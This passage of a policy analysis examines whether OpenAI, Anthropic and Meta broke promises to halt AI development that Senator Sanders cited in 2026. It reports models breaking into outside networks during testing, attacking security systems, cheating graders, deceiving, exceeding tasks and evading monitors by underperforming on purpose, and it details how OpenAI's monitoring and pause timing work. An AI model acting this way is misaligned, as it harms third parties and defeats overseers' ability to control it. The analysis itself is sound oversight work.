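For Meta, the relevant danger is a fully automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice. Meta has not said how well protected the victim was. If Irregular was right that the attack was unsophisticated, the attack probably falls short of this threshold. The loss-of-control scenarios that Meta added in 2026 do not fit well either, because they concern a lasting inability to evaluate or monitor a system, whereas engineers can close an open connection.

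Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a review on a technology blog, points out that offensive hacking is not among the four threats the policy covers. Most of Sanders' evidence concerns hacking ability, which therefore could not put an Anthropic model over a threshold, however strong it became.

That is a serious gap in the policy, and Anthropic's own findings make it look worse. In the same review, Anthropic identifies hacking as the biggest reason for changes in the August report. It traces those changes to a test of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access, and it reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity" by the models.

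Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the system card, a report released with its next models, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. A "low" rating does not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. The incidents are good evidence that the companies had overestimated their control over their models, which supports Sanders' argument that the race is dangerous, but they give less support to the charge of betrayal.

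### The AI-designed viruses

Sanders wrote that "this week we learned" that AI "has been used for the first time ever to create new viruses". He was almost certainly referring to *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, a paper by King, Driscoll and colleagues that *Science* published on August 6. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria, and TechRepublic also identified them as the viruses in the letter.

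The researchers, from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory, used Evo, a model that works somewhat like a chatbot but writes DNA instead of text. According to Zimmer (2026) in the New York Times, they trained it further on a well-studied virus called ΦX174 and about 15,000 of its relatives. Evo then produced 700,000 possible genomes. The researchers made DNA from 285 of the most promising and inserted it into bacteria. Sixteen of the genomes produced working viruses, some of which multiplied faster than ΦX174.

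The new viruses do not threaten people. They are based on ΦX174, which infects only bacteria, and the researchers had kept viruses that infect humans out of Evo's training data, along with similar viruses of animals, plants and fungi. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who did not take part, told Zimmer that the designs remained very similar to natural species.

"For the first time ever" is right if it refers to whole genomes that work. Other researchers had already used AI for parts of the task:

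- Jeremy Ratcliff (2024), in *Transformer model generated bacteriophage genomes are compositionally distinct from natural sequences*, examined 1,002 virus genomes written by an earlier model, megaDNA. He compared them with natural ones on a computer and did not make the viruses. Standard software classified only 58 percent as viral, and a simple program could usually tell them from natural genomes.
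- *Multiobjective learning and design of bacteriophage specificity* describes the use of machine learning to redesign one protein, the part of a virus that determines which bacteria it can infect.

"This week" is less accurate. The result had appeared in a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025. That was eleven months before the letter, so the companies had already had time to take it into account.

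The study has little bearing on the three promises. None of the three companies made Evo, and each company's framework applies to its own models. Even if OpenAI had made Evo, the result would not have reached its Critical threshold, because a virus that infects only bacteria is not comparable to the most dangerous human pathogens, and because people carried out the laboratory work.

The study could become relevant indirectly if an expert used a chatbot to run a tool like Evo, since the two together might do what neither could do alone. OpenAI would then have to judge whether its model had enabled the expert to develop a new threat. That would be difficult because, as Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Zimmer, there is no agreed way to assess the danger of a virus that has never existed. To use the study against OpenAI, Sanders would have needed evidence that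 one of the company's models could provide such help.

### The CIA director's remark

The phrase "akin to digital nuclear weapons" comes from a speech Ratcliffe gave at an Amazon Web Services conference on June 30. In the prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), he said that he had discussed the most advanced models with the president's security and economic advisers, and that the comparison "would not be misplaced". He did not name a model or cite a test. Sanders also quotes him as saying "almost like a doomsday device", which is not in the prepared text, so Ratcliffe must have said it off script or on another occasion.

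Ratcliffe and Sanders drew opposite lessons. Ratcliffe argued that the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach and had to "move fast" to keep ahead of America's adversaries. His comparison may still support Sanders's view of the danger, but it is one official's opinion of the technology in general, from a speech in favor of using more of it.

### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI's August 7 statement is far better evidence than anything in the letter, because it concerned a particular model and used the definition in the framework Sanders quoted. OpenAI had concluded the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities.

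OpenAI still did not say that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, only that it could not rule this out on the evidence it had. That statement would have been true if OpenAI had thought there was a 90 percent chance that Astra was Critical, but also if it had thought the chance was 20 percent, in which case Astra would probably have been below the threshold. OpenAI did not give a probability.

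Poor tests can also leave a company unable to rule out a capability, as Anthropic had found in biology. OpenAI could not rule one out for the more worrying reason that Astra had performed too well. On August 18, OpenAI still described the evidence as "preliminary" and said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that it did. It gave three main kinds of evidence:

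- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.
- Experts set Astra against a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

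The last two results are the most persuasive, since Astra could not have memorized flaws that nobody knew about. But they do not quite match the definition, which requires success across "many" critical systems. The expert assessments OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. The definition also requires no human intervention, which OpenAI summarized more loosely as working "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI may well have had more evidence than it published, and it had little reason to reach the finding lightly, since the finding delayed a major product.

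Sanders was therefore probably right about OpenAI on August 10, though the evidence available then did not establish it. A model can reach a threshold before its maker finishes testing it. OpenAI continued some work on Astra during August, so the version it judged at the end of the month may have been somewhat stronger than the one it tested at the beginning, but the early results were already strong enough to cause alarm.

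Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and it behaved better on OpenAI's tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did take part. In simulations of the cyber evaluation with production safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra was rated Critical and Sol High because OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on how it tends to behave. Sanders treated uncontrolled behavior as a sign that the threshold had been reached, but either can occur without the other.

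Astra's good behavior on these tests is only modestly reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in testing does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes get past the company's internal monitors.

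### Where Anthropic's models stood

By August 2026, Anthropic was applying ASL-3 protections to its leading models. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as the earlier Opus 4.8. It had made the same judgment about the thresholds for Mythos 5 in June, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but with less confidence that the model fell short of CB-2.

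On May 26, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons, saying that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". A revision may be sensible even when a model is close to the threshold, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the model is below the threshold because of its abilities or because of the new wording.

The evidence on CB-2 also depends heavily on judgment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a model Anthropic released after the letter, found that Anthropic's case rested mostly on exercises in which people tried to get expert-level help from the model. Anthropic concluded that the model was still too weak in strategic judgment, original ideas and reliable technical guidance to replace rare specialists. These are sensible things to examine, but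 there is no score at which the answer changes, so much depends on who runs the exercises and how hard they try.

The promises in force since February depended instead on the automation of AI research. According to a report published by Webull, the August Risk Report said Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's products and AI had made the company's research significantly faster. Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, and judged the threshold unmet. It was less confident than before because its models had begun to reach the top of the scale on its most concrete tests.

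The earlier assessment had already rested on thin evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February judgment relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for its models. The survey was not an independent check, since the respondents work for the company that wants to keep developing the model, though staff who use a model every day do know a lot about its weaknesses.

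Anthropic also had a stronger internal model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company described it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", though without a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Assessing only the released models would therefore have understated how close Anthropic was to its thresholds.

The best evidence of a missing safeguard appeared on August 14, four days after the letter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had been missing from those chats for eleven months. The Risk Report covered events up to July 15, 2026. If the gap ended by then, it began by mid-August 2025, and at least six months of it fell before Anthropic withdrew its old promise in February.

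This might be a breach of the older policy, if the rules then in force required the filters for contractors as well as for the public. It would still give little support to a pause in development, because the filters are a deployment measure. The promise Sanders quoted was also about a company that becomes unable to comply, whereas Anthropic had working filters and failed to switch them on.

### Where Meta's models stood

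Sanders cited no risk rating for any Meta model. Blunt Rochester did not ask for one either, although her letter contained about twenty detailed questions. Meta told Reuters how the test went wrong but did not say how it had classified the model.

If Meta followed its 2025 rule for releases, it judged every model it released to be two tiers below Critical. Release is therefore indirect evidence that a model had not reached that threshold. The evidence is weak for Muse Spark 1.1, because Meta tested it without its usual protections, and a model that is safe enough with them may be much more dangerous without them.

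Meta could settle the question by publishing its assessment of the version that carried out the attack, including whether the victim's network was well protected. Without that assessment, the incident justifies checking Meta's rating but not replacing it.

### Comparison by company

| Company | Threshold that mattered | Evidence | Reached by August 10, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical, in any of three areas | Could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra on August 7; concluded by September 1 that Astra had them | Probably |
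| Anthropic, 2023 promise | Any safety level whose required safeguards it could not provide | ASL-3 protections on its leading models, but filters missing from contractor chats for eleven months | Not shown; the missing filters might have required a delay in deployment |
| Anthropic, 2026 promises | Automation of AI research, together with conditions about competitors | The company judged the research threshold unmet, with declining confidence | No, by its own assessment |
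| Meta | Critical tier | A break-in during testing, through a connection left open by mistake | Not shown |

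## Whether the companies stopped

None of the three companies stopped developing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and Meta announced no pause. Sanders wrote that the companies were "still racing ahead". He was right that all three were still building stronger models, but he left out that OpenAI had begun to slow work on one of its models.

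He could not have known about some of the other pauses, because the companies described them only after his letter.

| Step | When it applied | When the company described it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts some use of its models in research clusters | From just after the July break-in at Hugging Face | August 18 |
| Anthropic stops all cybersecurity evaluations | From July 23 | July 30 |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | For two weeks after the break-in | August 18 |
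| Anthropic pauses higher-risk reinforcement learning | For several weeks after its July incidents | August 31 |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that misses new security requirements | From August 7 | August 7 |
| **Sanders sends his letter** | **August 10** | |
| OpenAI keeps its largest reinforcement learning run on hold | Until August 28 | August 18 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | September 3 |
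| OpenAI drops the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 28 | September 28 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17 | November 17 |

### What OpenAI paused before the letter

OpenAI wrote on August 18 that after the break-in it had immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters (the banks of computers on which staff train and test models) wherever the models could execute code or reach the internet through their tools. The company restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly", then reviewed its workloads (training runs, tests and other jobs) one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

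It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more common. This can make a model much better at long tasks such as programming. But the model often works with code and tools during training, so it can do damage long before release. It may also learn to cheat the grader. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pointed to their reinforcement learning as a source of the summer's incidents.

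The pause covered OpenAI's "latest models intended for deployment". Taken literally, that wording excludes models the company never meant to release, such as the research model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face.

OpenAI did not give exact dates for its two-week pause. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused certain training "for two weeks after" the incident, which suggests late July and early August. Nolan placed the pause in August. If it began in July, it may have ended before Sanders wrote his letter.

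The August 7 pause was the first that OpenAI explicitly tied to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter requirements, including isolated testing environments, limits on network access, and encryption of the model's weights. Work that met the requirements could continue. OpenAI said it took these steps "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely". On the day of the letter, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company was pausing some of its work on Astra but would eventually release the model.

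### What continued in August

On August 18, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that "a significant number" of Astra workloads would remain paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. It was moving safety and alignment work first. Some Astra training and testing already met the requirements and continued, as did smaller-scale training of other models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued, and that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

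OpenAI said that securing its research environments had delayed frontier research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. It did not say what share of its training had stopped, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it slowed down overall.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. It said the larger runs it had held back were for "future versions of Astra", so it was already training successors when it announced on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

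### The safeguards on Astra

OpenAI described separate safeguards for work inside the company and for release. Inside the company, it encrypted saved versions of Astra, restricted access to them and isolated the computers that run code written by the model. According to the system card, OpenAI also required Astra models to pass alignment tests before internal use, and restricted that use for an initial period before making the models more widely available to staff as coding agents.

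The monitoring system uses small detectors to check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first flag. That is still far better than in July, when OpenAI's models were at work for days before the company noticed the break-in. OpenAI leaves the pause to its staff, although Nolan described it as automatic.

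For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time in tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model's refusals, OpenAI also relied on filters outside the model, stricter treatment of accounts it considered risky, and a monitor that stops apparently unauthorized actions. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

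OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations would get it first and paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. The US government reviewed the model before its release under a voluntary arrangement whose details are not public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to explain the process to Fortune (2026), so the review gives outsiders little basis for judging the safeguards.

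### The Astra models that followed

By late September, OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and was planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) called the pace of releases "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is good evidence that OpenAI would give up a planned product for safety reasons, but weak evidence that the company was following the promise Sanders quoted. The halt clause has no threshold for deception, and OpenAI could withhold the model from release without stopping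 all work on it.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical for cybersecurity and rated Astra High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). As of April 2025, no OpenAI model had reached Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that the company added stricter safeguards that might get in the way of some legitimate security research. By November 2026, OpenAI was selling Sol as its "go-to model for everyday work", according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

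### Two readings of OpenAI's promise

OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On a strict reading, all work that makes the model more capable must stop until that standard exists. The framework's main text requires sufficient safeguards during development, which supports a looser reading that any piece of work may continue as long as its safeguards are adequate.

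OpenAI's conduct fits the looser reading. It judged each workload separately and paused only those that did not comply with its new requirements. Even the two-week pause stopped only some of Astra's training.

OpenAI has two possible defenses under the strict reading. The first is that the halt applies only once a model is Critical, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra was Critical until September 1. By then, it also considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, so there was nothing left to halt. But accepting this defense would reward a company for testing slowly. OpenAI could keep training while it remained unsure whether a model was Critical, then announce the finding and the release together.

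The other defense is that OpenAI may already have had a Critical standard. The clause requires the company to specify the safeguards but not to publish them, and by August 7 its security requirements were specific enough to determine which Astra work complied. If those requirements met a Critical standard, the halt could have ended within hours. However, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its training safeguards in late September. By then it had described many individual measures but had not published a standard outsiders could use to check whether they were enough.

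The strict reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "halt", and by that reading OpenAI probably broke its promise. The looser reading fits the promise's purpose better, because testing Astra on an isolated, closely monitored computer is much less dangerous than a training run with a route to the internet. But under the looser reading, OpenAI can keep its promise without stopping if it follows security rules, and OpenAI decides whether those rules are strict enough.

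There is also some doubt about whether OpenAI met the looser standard. Its monitoring depends partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to. Fortune reported that some people thought the type of monitoring OpenAI had added was insufficient. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing. The isolation measures are preventive controls, so Adler's remark is too sweeping if he meant that OpenAI had none. But OpenAI gave no results from tests of these measures in its posts of August 18 and September 1, so an outsider could not tell how well they worked.

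Sam Altman gave a broader reason for the slowdown than the Critical threshold. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This reason is closer to Anthropic's 2023 promise than to OpenAI's own, which doesn't compare progress in capabilities with progress in safety.

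OpenAI also announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision could settle which reading applies to future models, but it could not change what the framework required of OpenAI in August.

### Anthropic's partial pauses

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it began searching old test runs for break-ins. It disclosed this on July 30, before Sanders wrote his letter. Stopping the tests prevented further accidents of the same kind but left the company free to train stronger models.

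The more relevant pause became public three weeks after the letter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) says the company paused "higher-risk RL environments" on unreleased models for several weeks. In reinforcement learning (RL), an environment is the set of tasks and tools with which a model practices. During the pause, Anthropic built a program that detects attempts to escape an environment and blocks them before they take effect. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a human review or an improved version of the program.

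Nolan summarized this as a pause in the training of unreleased models, which is broader than what Anthropic described. The company did not say it had paused lower-risk environments or the earlier stages of training. It also did not give exact dates, so it is unclear how much of the pause came before August 10.

The announcement changed how OpenAI and Anthropic compared. On August 14, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Five days later, Axios contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's insistence that its safeguards made one unnecessary, but noted that "neither is stopping". Anthropic had also paused some training, so part of the contrast came from what the companies had chosen to disclose and when.

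Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, its stronger internal model, but that did not mean it was slowing down. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, and its staff used Model 2 heavily for programming and producing data. An unreleased model can still speed up the development of the next one. Anthropic also kept releasing models. By September 4, OpenAI had used Claude Fable 5.1 as a comparison for Astra, according to Patience (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

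Some of Anthropic's most disruptive measures predated the summer's incidents. In April, it froze all changes to the environments used in its main training runs for about a month, because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as tasks that a model could cheat on, and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The freeze was not a pause in training, but it shows that Anthropic was willing to give up some speed before anyone outside was asking it to.

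Anthropic's promises in force in August required none of this, since it judged that no model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Still, the reinforcement learning pause resembles the one described in its withdrawn 2023 promise. Anthropic stopped the training it could not monitor well enough, built the missing safeguard and then resumed. Its later pause on general releases, announced on November 30, was also voluntary.

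In a September follow-up on the incidents, Anthropic wrote that the most worrying behaviors were still difficult to identify before release, and that reducing cheating during training becomes harder as models improve.

### Meta's silence

Sanders' description fits Meta best. On August 5, Meta launched Muse Code, its first coding agent, to compete with products from OpenAI and Anthropic. The next day, it confirmed to Fortune that one of its models had behaved similarly to the models in the other companies' incidents. A spokesperson said Meta was investigating and would "issue a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

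Meta did not announce a pause in training or testing, either then or in the following weeks. On September 2, Nolan called Anthropic the second leading lab, after OpenAI, to reveal that it had paused some advanced training. Both companies disclosed their pauses late, so Meta may have changed its procedures privately, but it has given the public no reason to believe that it slowed down.

This does not show that Meta broke its promise. Meta promised to stop only if it had a model in the critical tier, and nobody has shown that it had one.

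### Replies to the letter

None of the three companies is known to have replied publicly to Sanders. The Next Web reported on August 10 that none had responded. On September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra, Sanders repeated his demand for an immediate pause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* mentioned no answer from the companies to his August letter or the September demand.

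OpenAI and Anthropic publicly explained their pauses as responses to the incidents and to what they had found in their own models. Neither mentioned Sanders in its main announcement. Some people in the industry instead credited the employees' letter on slowing AI development, according to Nolan. Sanders' letter cannot have caused the August 7 slowdown, which came three days before it, and OpenAI's two-week pause had probably also begun before the letter.

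The closest the companies came to an answer was to call for joint action. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters on August 18 that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries", according to Forlini. On August 31, Anthropic called for the industry to agree soon on a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for setting a common pace. Sanders had asked each company to stop on its own while others continued, and neither offered to do so.

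## Whether the promises called for a general pause, and who could enforce them

Keeping the promises would not amount to a general pause in AI development, even if Sanders was right that they still stood, that their conditions were met, and that the companies had not stopped. OpenAI would halt work on Astra, Meta would stop developing one critical model, and Anthropic would pause training until it had the safeguards for its next level. Each could resume once it judged its safeguards sufficient, and could keep building weaker models in the meantime. Google and the other developers that Sanders did not write to would continue as before.

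Sanders' demand had no such limits and made no exception for safe models. He can ask companies for more than they promised, but they would not break their pledges by refusing to do more than those pledges required.

Sanders probably meant a general pause, since the bill he announced in September would pause advanced AI development in general. But he may have meant something narrower. Shortly after "Pause AI development", he added "Stop building machines that humans cannot control", and in his closing threat he demanded only "appropriate action". If he meant only the models that a company cannot control, his demand is much closer to what the companies promised.

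### Companies that cannot contain their models

A better argument for a wider pause is that if a company's containment is unreliable, halting one model leaves its other models running with the same weak safeguards. OpenAI and Meta wrote their promises as if danger came from one model at a time. But the break-in at Hugging Face exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment and monitoring that could affect any capable model the company ran. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

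thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, takes a position of this kind. He had opposed forcing companies to slow down for its own sake, but wanted any company that failed safety requirements to pause training its most advanced models until it could pass. After the break-in, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems, and that Anthropic and others should check whether they did too.

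This argument justifies stopping more than one model, but it applies to each company separately. Anthropic's and Meta's models got out through connections left open by mistake, which are quicker to fix than models that find their own way out. Each company's stop would also end once it could contain its models again.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to judging the whole industry. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Coming from someone so senior at one of the three companies, this strongly supports Sanders' worry, but it gives less support to his demand for a pause, because a company can go slower than maximum speed without stopping.

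The argument from containment also doesn't rely on the promises. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's AI safety law, declared that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A company that let its models attack strangers would fail to take due care even if it had never published a safety framework. Sanders could therefore use the containment failures to show that the race is dangerous, but he would need the text of the promises to show that the companies broke them.

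### The workers' petition

The petition that Sanders mentioned, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI. They warned that the pace of such development might exceed people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time".

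The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted that the text does not call for a stop or a pause.

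The first 1,224 signers included many senior people. Anthropic's signers included Amodei and the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. OpenAI's included Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and Saachi Jain, who runs safety. Meta's included its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue. Under Meta's 2026 framework, the person in Yue's post helps decide whether a model is critical. The petition had 1,324 signers when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it.

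An early count by Andrew Trask, which thezvi reproduced, shows how support varied:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. They are also weak evidence of what the other employees think, since people may decline to sign for many reasons. thezvi suspected that the organizers had concentrated on senior staff, in which case the petition would reflect the views of prominent researchers better than those of the whole workforce.

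OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition as companies. OpenAI said the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future". Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic had called in June for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

According to press accounts, the signers believed that no company could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both prefer a slow race to a fast one. Each still does better by going fast, either to take the lead over a slower rival or to keep up with a fast one, so they end up in the race that neither wanted. An agreement helps only if each can check that the other is keeping it, which is why the signers asked for technical tools as well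 as rules.

The petition's signers wrote more cautiously of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which a company can resist. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training that summer without any agreement. But those pauses were short and partial, so they don't show that a company could withstand stopping for a year while its competitors continued.

Sanders described the petition fairly. He quoted its warning accurately, and "pause button" is a reasonable description of a mechanism that people build now and may use later. He simplified a little, because the signers addressed the US government rather than the international community, and pacing can also mean slowing down without stopping. "Top scientists" accurately describes several of the best-known signers.

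Sanders cited petition signers who wanted a way to pause AI development, then asked their employers to pause before it existed, each without any assurance that the others would do the same. A signer could accept the whole petition and still reject his demand. Some signers would have been more sympathetic to it than others. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wanted the world to prepare for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who writes as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of MIRI, a research organization that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the petition understated the danger. He doubted that security measures could constrain AI systems that were improving themselves.

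### The Seoul commitments

Sanders left out the promise that all three companies made in the same words at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Meta opened its 2025 framework by stating that it had signed the Seoul commitments and was acting in line with them.

This sentence would have served Sanders better because he could have quoted it against all three companies instead of treating three different conditions as one. It also covers development, so it avoids the ambiguity of Anthropic's "and/or".

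The Seoul clause would have helped most against Anthropic, because Anthropic's 2026 promises to delay development depend on its competitors and the clause has no such condition. Anthropic might have replied that it was free to change its own thresholds, but that answer would make the Seoul promise look rather empty.

The clause does not call for a general pause. It applies to "a model or system", leaves the company to assess the risks, and allows work to go ahead if they are low enough. It is also voluntary, so neither the British nor the South Korean government could have fined a company for ignoring it.

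### When a framework has legal force

In California, a safety framework is no longer purely voluntary. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most advanced models. Because the developer must implement the framework as well as publish it, departing from it breaks the law.

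The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. Sanders wrote that the companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, and $1 million is 0.01 percent of $10 billion. A fine of that size would not stop a company that wanted to continue, though a public finding that it had ignored its own safety rules might hurt the company more.

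In an early test of the law, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The group could not sue for penalties itself, because only the attorney general can do that under the law.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its current framework but lets it change that framework if it publishes and explains the new version. Once Anthropic and Meta had replaced the sentences Sanders quoted, the law did not require them to follow the old wording. OpenAI's promise to halt was still current in August 2026, so it is the promise a state could most plausibly have tried to enforce. The attorney general would still have had to prove that OpenAI's partial pauses fell short of what "halt further development" requires, and that the company had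 adopted that text as its framework under the law.

Outsiders would also struggle to find the evidence. Developers must send summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally to the state, but those summaries are confidential. The ban on false or misleading statements exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would protect a company that had honestly misjudged a model.

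The July break-ins did not trigger California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One probable reason is that lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the same request. The change would close part of the gap that worried Sanders, because a promise to stop development concerns a model before anyone sells it. But requiring developers to monitor a model is much milder than requiring them to stop developing it.

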